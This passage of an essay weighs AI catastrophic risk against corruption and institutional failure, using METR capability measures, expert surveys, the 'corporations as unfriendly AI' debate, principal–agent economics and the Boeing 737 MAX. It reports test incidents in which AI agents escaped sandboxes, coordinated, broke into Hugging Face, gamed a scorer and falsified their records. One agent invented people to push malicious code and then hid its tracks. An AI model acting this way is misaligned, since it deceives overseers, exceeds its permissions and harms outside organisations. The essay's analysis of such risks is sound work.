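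Carlsmith's chain also leaves out deliberate misuse. For example, a terrorist group might use AI to make a pathogen, even if the AI were not misaligned. For the attack to succeed, the model would have to give real help, the group would have to succeed in the laboratory, and the disease would have to spread despite vaccines and quarantine.

### How capable are the systems?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of progress towards the systems in Carlsmith's first step. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the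 model six times on each task and fits a curve, which has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The horizon of the best models had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

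A 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace someone for two working days. METR's professionals start each task with no prior context, like new employees, so a person who knew the project would often need less time. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single value. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, a consistent error in those times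 as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to show that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

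In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Progress remained exponential on some tasks that a computer can check. But when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

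AI agents, which are models that use tools and act by themselves over many steps, do worse on real work than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. This implies that they succeed about half the time on real tasks of perhaps two or three hours, at a time when the best models were already too capable for METR's older tasks to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the famous forecasts badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening. His case about the present level is strong, but OpenAI's data also show the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks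 doubling in seven months.

Progress could speed up further if AI does more of the research that produces better AI. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own index of benchmark scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed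 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure.

Readers drew different conclusions from this. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that simply extending the acceleration would give superintelligence within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity would lose control of its future in 2027. METR itself was calmer about existing models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, although they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

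There is strong evidence of movement towards Carlsmith's first step, but it is not clear that the systems he described exist yet. His second step is easier to support. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and in a survey the median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

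### The breach of Hugging Face

The best evidence on whether AI systems seek power in unintended ways comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. Each agent had a program to attack and a hidden code to retrieve as proof of success. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it had given them fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

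OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The models write out their reasoning before they act, so the investigators could follow it. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks. They then wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained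 each code. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, but the attack gained them nothing.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. About 7 per cent of the agents whose records the investigators examined had falsified parts of those records. Every case the investigators noticed was a small trial, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases.

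The agents were misaligned in the plain sense that they pursued aims OpenAI did not intend. Their behavior also resembles an old prediction by Bostrom and others that systems with very different goals would tend to seek access and resources, because these help with almost any goal. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

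But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the published findings shows a lasting goal beyond that. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. The figure is the company's own, but it suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also had to read most of the records with AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. Finding out how training produced the behaviour would require access to the models and their training data. METR wants independent investigators to have that access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges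 independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra used the same phrase in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) and added that it might be the last one.

### A second case in Britain

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found something similar in its own work. It had set agents a security challenge on simulated networks and run it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

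That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real-world harm.

AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and it did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI does not know how far the agent reasoned as if the targets were part of a fictional exercise.

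AISI's runs are valuable mainly because they involved another company's model and a different tester, so nobody can attribute the July events to one bad training run at OpenAI. They also give a rough idea of frequency, since more than nine runs in ten went as AISI intended, even under permissive conditions.

As these cases show, AI systems have now deceived people and broken into real organisations against their developers' wishes. That is good evidence for Carlsmith's third step but doesn't establish it, because developers may yet find such behaviour easy to train away. The damage was far below the level in his fourth step, and nobody has yet seen a system keep power after people tried to take it back.

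### Normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, make the fullest case against expecting the later steps. They argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that a system that disastrously misread its instructions would fail at small jobs first, so nobody would trust it with a large one.

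They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could show this. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Better measurements soon ruled the collision out.

The breach of Hugging Face weakens the argument about small jobs, because OpenAI had not trusted those agents with anything. They reached other people's computers during a test meant to decide what safeguards the models needed. AISI concluded from its own case that agents used in internal research may cause harm, as well as models sold to the public. But Narayanan and Kapoor want society to rely on ordinary defences that work whether or not an AI is aligned, and such defences did limit the damage. A maintainer read the malicious code and refused to approve it, and Hugging Face cut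 off the intruders.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models have no dependable understanding of the world and that making them larger will not produce general intelligence. But in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he wrote that unreliable systems are dangerous too if people connect them to enough of the world. The July agents, for example, attacked a company because of a false theory about how OpenAI would grade their work.

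Better evidence for the sceptics comes from biology. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks the novices attempted tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from genetic material. The main outcome was the share who completed the core sequence of tasks, which was 5.2 per cent in the AI group (about four people) and 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group (about five).

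This seriously weakens the claim that chatbots in 2025 could turn amateurs into bioweapon makers, but it does not show that they gave no help. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The models were also more than a year old by the time of the July breach, and trained scientists might gain more than novices do.

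### What probability do experts give?

Narayanan and Kapoor separately object to estimating the probability of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to make such an estimate. Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past AI catastrophes. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as guesswork that looks more exact than it is.

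Two large surveys have collected judgements about the risk from AI. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. In the 2022 *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them.

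| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, but within the next 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
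| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |

The researchers' answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different researchers answered the two questions, and mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. For the hundred-year question, the mean was 14.4 per cent, far above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been keener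 to reply.

The two surveys' results differ partly because their questions differ. Disempowerment includes futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything, so it should be more likely than extinction. But experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered identical questions, and their estimates of extinction risk still differed by a factor of about eight.

This is partly because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts in its dangers. Superforecasters start from how often things have happened before, which works well for elections and wars but gives a very low figure for anything new. In a later project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had sceptics and worried experts discuss the question for weeks. Afterwards, the sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 per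 cent, and the worried experts' was 20 per cent. Much of their disagreement was about how soon things would go wrong, since their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes over a thousand years were much closer, at 30 and 40 per cent.

The superforecasters have a poor record so far at predicting how fast AI improves. In 2022 they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. It did so in July 2025. That is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' lowest figures, but being right about the speed of AI progress does not make someone right about whether AI will kill anyone. Neither survey reflects the events of 2026.

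Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can calculate this probability. Eight outside reviewers who put their own numbers into Carlsmith's chain, or a similar one, reached totals from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. The probability should still be included, because anyone who decides how much to spend on the problem implicitly assumes some value for it. The surveys support a range from a few tenths of a per cent to about 10 per cent this century, though some serious people give higher or lower estimates. Anyone ranking the two problems has to consider that whole range.

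### The steps nobody has seen

Experts agree more about today's systems. More than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. It concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently but were improving in the relevant areas, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was. The report came out before the July breach, but in November METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's mid-July models.

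The case for a catastrophe is therefore still speculative in that it depends on assumptions about the later steps. Misbehaviour of the kind seen in July would have to grow much faster than people's ability to detect and stop it, and then defeat every defence permanently. The evidence so far is mixed. People stopped the agents each time, but AISI admits that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. Nobody can wait for complete proof, because only the catastrophe itself would provide it.

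The worst outcome of institutional failure is speculative in the same way. Bryan Caplan's thousand-year world tyranny depends on conditions that no government has ever met. Someone who excludes AI catastrophe from the comparison because it depends on unproven steps has to exclude permanent tyranny too. The comparison is then between the harm each problem does now, and corruption and fraud do far more.

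## Are corporations and governments already a kind of unfriendly AI?

Some people reject the choice between corruption now and AI later, because they think companies and governments already are the dangerous AI. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Companies and states pursue narrow goals, such as profit or power, with far greater resources than any one person has.
2. Nobody can reliably stop them or change their goals.
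3. People fear AI because it could be powerful, narrow in its goals and out of control, so the AI problem has already arrived.
4. Society should therefore tame its organisations before it worries about software.

Even if a company were an unfriendly AI in every respect, it would not follow that corruption should take priority over work on safe AI, because a faster and stronger unfriendly AI might be a more urgent problem.

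### From LessWrong to science fiction

Soon after blogospheroid compared organisations with levers, another LessWrong post, *The UFAI among us* (UFAI is short for unfriendly AI), argued that corporations are already AIs that split their tasks among many people. It called them poorly designed because they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly. It also said that corporations form alliances and seek status much as people do, and suggested that any mind of about that intelligence might develop values like ours when facing competition. One reader replied that corporations are made of people, which would explain the resemblance. The author later admitted using "unfriendly AI" more for emotional impact than accuracy.

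A newcomer to the site put the case more formally, arguing that economists model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations improve their own thinking when they hire analysts, buy computers and pay for AI research. Luke Muehlhauser had objected that organisations lack a person's versatility, since an oil company drills wells better than any person but doesn't compose better music. He added that skull size limits the brains in an organisation, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. The newcomer replied that an oil company has no use for music, and that many organisations already have warehouses full of computers.

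Mike Travers, who blogs as mtraven, described capitalism as a hostile AI in 2013. In a later essay he called AI and capitalism offshoots of the same thing, the systematic pursuit of goals by calculation. He argued that existing "money and power maximizers" would drive the development of AI, so anyone who wants to contain its risks has to deal with human institutions. His argument supports including institutional reform in AI safety, but it doesn't show that companies are a greater danger than AI.

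Two science fiction writers, one of them Ted Chiang, brought the idea to a much larger audience in December 2017. Writing for BuzzFeed, Chiang used Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. According to Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), he thought Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". The machines to worry about already exist, he wrote, and "we just call them corporations". Chiang went further in a later essay, discussed in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023) on Bruce Schneier's blog, arguing that an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still do as much harm as the consulting firm McKinsey if those owners were corporations.

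In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Charlie Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Companies need revenue to survive, so they all seek money, whatever they make. Some seek it by changing the rules they operate under. Regulators are supposed to prevent this, but Stross described how they can fail through regulatory capture, which is hard to avoid when the only people who understand an industry have worked in it. They can also act too late. The European Union's rule on website cookies arrived in 2011, by which time websites could track people without cookies.

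Stross's own examples also show that control can work. Cars in the 1950s did not come with seat belts as standard, and he credits regulation with making today's cars much safer. Cars still kill about 1.25 million people a year, so the success is far from complete, but it counts against the premise that nobody can restrain companies. Stross also acknowledges that a company has several aims at once, unlike the single-minded AI of the thought experiments, and that the law would do even worse against true AIs that change too fast for it.

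### What the likeness can prove

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander agreed that companies resemble unfriendly AI but thought Chiang had drawn the wrong lesson. Alexander's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) describes both companies and future AIs as "non-human optimizers". Everyone at Facebook knows that people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this, and an AI might similarly understand human values without caring about them. Alexander therefore found the resemblance a reason to worry more about AI. He compared arguing that AI is harmless because companies resemble it to arguing that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant because the stars are the real ones. He also pointed out that the fear of AI began with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, not with Silicon Valley's billionaires, as Chiang's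 diagnosis requires.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misread an essay about capitalism as an essay about AI. One noted that Chiang's comparison could count against AI risk only if capitalism were harmless, which is the opposite of what Chiang believes. This is a fair defence, but if both dangers are real, the comparison alone doesn't show which should take priority. People still argue as if it did. For example, Ward (2026) opens *What you hate about AI is the capitalism* with Chiang's remark that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism.

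In the comments on *The UFAI among us*, Yudkowsky argued that people used the comparison between corporations and unfriendly AI to move work away from a badly neglected risk and towards a cause that already has millions of supporters. He also found it odd that they applied the label "unfriendly AI" to corporations but seldom to governments or religions. Another reader extended it to ancient Egypt, with its pyramids, and to the Aztecs, with their human sacrifices, and asked whether a term that covers every human group still means anything.

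### Speed, copies and staff

Critics of the comparison mostly rely on five differences, and some of them hold up better than others.

Corporations and AI agents differ in speed. According to Stross, Uber had been operating for eight years when Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July found a way round their test within hours. A government that needs years to correct a company cannot correct something that acts in hours unless somebody has put safeguards in place beforehand.

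AI models are also easier to copy than companies. A company that wants a second office as good as its first has to hire and train people, and may fail. Anyone who has the file containing a trained model can run as many identical copies as their computers can handle, and training a model costs far more than running it.

Self-improvement is harder to judge. On LessWrong, the essayist Gwern Branwen cited research by the physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West on more than 23,000 listed companies, in which profit per employee fell as companies grew because the burdens of bureaucracy outweighed the savings from size. This helps explain why no company has improved itself enough to rule the world, but it doesn't show that software could. Another commenter pointed out that computing clusters have the same problem, because adding processors adds the work of coordinating them. Companies that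 use AI to build better AI also blur the distinction between corporate and software self-improvement, since the organisation and the software then improve together.

Organisations depend on people who can refuse to take part in wrongdoing, such as soldiers whom a dictator orders to shoot or accountants whom a fraudulent chief executive needs to keep quiet. Their ability to refuse often fails to prevent large crimes, as famines and massacres show, but it makes them slower and harder to hide. This check would weaken if software replaced the staff. *Ascended Economy?*, another of Alexander's essays, imagines companies so automated that they run without human control.

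The last difference is that people inside an organisation want different things. Salespeople want bonuses, engineers want interesting problems, and a department may compete harder with another department than with a rival company. Copies of one AI model might all pursue the same goal. Most of the agents in the July breach joined the attack, but some refused, so similar models given similar tasks do not always act together.

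### Should people practise on organisations first?

The best argument for putting organisations first appeared in the comments under the newcomer's post. A commenter wrote that anyone who fears an AI that improves itself very fast should start by making a slow optimiser friendly, such as North Korea, Microsoft, the United Nations or any non-profit. This is easier because there is more time, researchers can test theories on organisations that already exist, and the goals of an organisation are still simple enough to understand. By this argument, if people can't make even these organisations friendly, they have no hope with a faster system.

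The critics replied that organisations may be harder to align than AI, because they are made up of people, who lie, embezzle, forget instructions and rationalise what they have done. A computer's parts do exactly what the program specifies, with fewer layers between the parts and the goal.

This reply is weaker now than when it was made, because developers no longer write an AI's goals line by line. They train a model on huge amounts of text, reward it for good answers, and then have to find out what goals it ended up with. And although the processor still doesn't lie to the memory, the July agents falsified records.

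A better reply is that researchers can experiment on AI in ways that nobody can experiment on a government. The UK AI Security Institute could repeat its security challenge with different models, but nobody can rerun Enron with a different board. Developers can also read much of a model's written reasoning, retrain it, or test it in situations it can't tell from real ones. By the commenter's own criterion of learning from tests, software is often easier to practise on than an institution.

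The inference from failure is also too strong, because it holds only if making organisations friendly is a simpler case of the same task, as adding is part of multiplying. Engineers learned to build very safe airliners while accountants were still failing to stop fraud, because the two tasks need different skills. People have been trying to make governments serve the governed for more than two thousand years, with partial success, and if AI safety had to wait for complete success, it would never begin. Another LessWrong reader replied to Travers that mathematicians and software engineers will probably do more good working on AI than on the financial system, even if both are dangerous.

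A weaker form of the argument still holds. The commenter who proposed it was interested in how to arrange agents that may be stupid, corrupt or evil so that the whole is none of these. That sounded remote from AI in 2012, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were effectively an organisation. Supervisors of such groups will want to know when inspectors collude with the people they inspect, and when one employee's refusal stops a crime. Corruption researchers have evidence on both. How much of it applies to AI agents is unknown, because they don't have careers, families or a fear of prison.

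### Caplan, Grace and the long record of organisations

Bryan Caplan, the economist who estimated the chance of a permanent tyranny, used existing governments as a reason to worry less about AI. In 2016 Yudkowsky asked him which step in the case for dangerous AI he denied. Caplan accepted that AIs are not automatically nice, and that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, would have reason to seize resources and deceive its programmers. He denied that AI was likely to become far more capable very fast, and said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son could drive, which was ten years away.

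Without that step, he saw little reason to worry that AIs wouldn't automatically be nice, since no human group is either. He found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerous, but only because many governments would deliberately make them so, and this scared him no more than the nasty governments that already exist. He even thought AI might help a little in nuclear politics, where human error and passion have played a large part.

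Yudkowsky asked whether Caplan thought a paperclip-making AI would be harmless even if it were smarter than people, would never get that smart, or would never exist unless a government built it deliberately. One of Caplan's readers had noticed that the last option conflicted with what Caplan had just agreed, that an ordinary goal gives an AI reasons to take resources and deceive people. If so, an AI could be dangerous without anyone intending it. The July breach supports the reader's point, because OpenAI didn't intend it. Driverless taxis were also carrying passengers in several American cities before the ten years were up. Neither fact shows how fast AI will improve from here, which is what the two men really disagreed about. If AI stays about as powerful as a government, Caplan's comparison is sensible but offers little comfort, because governments have killed so many people.

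In 2022, Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, used the comparison to argue against the case for AI doom. In outline, that case holds that advanced AI will pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad for people if pursued without limit, and that such systems will be capable enough to take control. Grace replaced "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, their goals don't match humanity's, and they can do things that no individual can, so the same argument implies that they will destroy the world. Corporations do cause serious problems, but people have mostly kept those problems within bounds, so the argument must be missing something.

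She expected people to reply that corporations are made of people, or are not clever or coherent enough. If those differences matter, she said, the argument should include them, and someone has to show that AI will differ from corporations in those ways. Her readers listed much the same differences as the critics above, and added that large conspiracies of people tend to leak, while copies of an AI could coordinate in secret. One reader called the comparison with corporations the weakest argument in her essay.

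The replies answer the claim that AI can't be worse than a corporation, but they also concede Grace's point that being superhuman and badly aimed is not enough for a catastrophe. The case has to rest on speed, copying and coherence, which researchers can measure. Her objection is weaker against Joe Carlsmith's argument than against the simple outline, because he asks separately whether misaligned systems would do great damage and whether people would fail to stop them.

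Her argument also raises a problem for Stross and Chiang. If companies really are unfriendly AIs, humanity has lived with unfriendly AI for centuries and grown much richer, which is a reason to worry less about both companies and AI. But if AI is far more dangerous than companies, our experience with companies is a poor guide to it, and reining them in would not bring AI under control.

### What economists know about unfaithful agents

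Shareholders who hire a manager and developers who train a model both face the principal–agent problem. Economists have worked on it since the 1970s, and their simplest model shows both what they can offer and what they assume. An owner pays a manager a fixed salary plus a share *b* of output. Output depends on the manager's effort, which the owner can't see, and on luck. The share that leaves the two of them best off together is

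b = 1 ÷ (1 + r × c × σ²)

where r is how much the manager dislikes risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant, and σ² is how much luck affects output. If luck plays no part, b is 1 and the manager keeps everything that extra effort produces. If r × c × σ² equals 1, the best share is a half. The owner then gets less effort than they would like, and no contract can fully fix this.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom extended the model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) to jobs with several tasks, only some of which the owner can measure. A strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest, so a weaker reward can produce better work. When a school pays teachers by test scores, they teach to the test. This research is useful to people who train AI because a model rewarded only for passing automated checks may learn to pass them without doing the work well.

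Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield took a different lesson from economics in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). No employment contract lists everything an employee must not do. Someone told to carry boxes across a room quickly will still walk around a vase in the way, because people use shared customs to fill the gaps in their instructions. When people don't fill those gaps, courts do. An AI would need some substitute for both the customs and the courts.

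The economists' models depend on conditions that AI may not meet. In these models, the owner can't see the manager's effort but knows that the manager wants money and an easy life. Developers often don't know what goal their AI system is pursuing, so they can't calculate a reward that would keep it honest. The threat of dismissal works on a manager who needs the salary, but there is no reason to assume it would work the same way on software.

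Robin Hanson, an economist who has debated Yudkowsky for years, argued in 2019 that principal-agent research gives no reason to think cleverer agents cause disasters. But Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), found that economists have rarely modelled an agent much more capable than its principal, and that they usually assume somebody can enforce the contract. The research therefore doesn't cover the worst case, in which the agent is far more capable and nobody can enforce the contract. William Black's control frauds come close to this case, but someone outside the company, such as a prosecutor, can still stop the chief executive. With AI, outside intervention works only while people can still switch the system off.

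## Does safe AI depend on maintenance work that is being neglected?

Before anyone can switch off a dangerous AI system, somebody has to notice the danger and somebody in charge has to act. This depends on a lot of dull maintenance work, such as auditing companies, checking test set-ups, keeping computers secure, reporting incidents, staffing regulators and protecting whistleblowers. People get little credit for this work because success means that nothing goes wrong.

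A safety finding usually has to get through five steps before it protects anyone. Corruption, polarisation or regulatory capture (when a regulator serves the industry it is meant to oversee) can stop it on the way.

| Step | How it can break |
|---|---|
| Somebody finds a hazard | Managers give testers too little time, or reward them for passing products |
| The finder reports it | The company threatens critics with dismissal or buys their silence |
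| Managers act | Their bonuses depend on the launch date |
| Outsiders verify | The company picks and pays its auditor, a captured regulator takes its word, or people dismiss a finding because of the party behind it |
| The law enforces | Legislators depend on the industry's donations, or each party repeals the other's rules |

If every step had to work, the chance of a finding having any effect would be the five chances multiplied together. With invented figures of 90 per cent for four of the steps and 30 per cent for the fifth, the result is 0.9⁴ × 0.3, or about 20 per cent. Doubling the weak step's chance of working raises the result to 39 per cent, whereas making one of the strong steps perfect raises it only to 22 per cent. In practice, one step can sometimes make up for another's failure, as when a prosecutor finds what an auditor missed. Several steps can also fail together, as in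 control fraud, where the chief executive controls most of them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had added MCAS so that the plane would handle like older 737s despite its larger engines. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

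Discovery, the first step, had worked at Boeing. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that staff had noticed dangers in MCAS years earlier. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on by mistake, and described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether the plane was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

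The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees certify parts of a plane on its behalf. At least four of these employees at Boeing knew about the ten-second result, and none of them told the FAA. When Boeing surveyed such employees in 2016, 39 per cent of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent said they worried about what would happen if they reported it.

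Boeing's managers had a strong reason to keep MCAS hidden. They had promised airlines that pilots who already flew 737s would not need simulator training. Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of every plane it sold to Southwest Airlines if that training turned out to be necessary.

FAA oversight failed as well. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots should learn did not know. The plane's chief technical pilot found out in November 2016 and did not tell them, so American pilots' manuals left MCAS out. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the flaw could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left unfixed. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

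Enforcement was slow and partial. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot, the only person to stand trial. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing offered to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal, then dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request.

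Only part of this was corruption. Boeing admitted deceiving the FAA, but the four-second assumption was, as far as anyone has shown, a mistake. The aviation industry had also lobbied, lawfully, for a statute that let manufacturers do more of their own certification, and the president signed it 24 days before the first crash. Prosecuting fraud would have addressed the deception but not the assumption or the statute.

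The engineering fix was simple. The new software compares the two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. Engineers could have written it before the plane ever carried passengers, so nearly all of the failure came after the hazard was discovered. The MAX is therefore a good example of what neglected maintenance can do, but an imperfect precedent for AI, because AI developers often don't know the fix.

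### Tests with the internet left on

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Each model's task was to attack a fictional company and retrieve a hidden code. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment the models were using.

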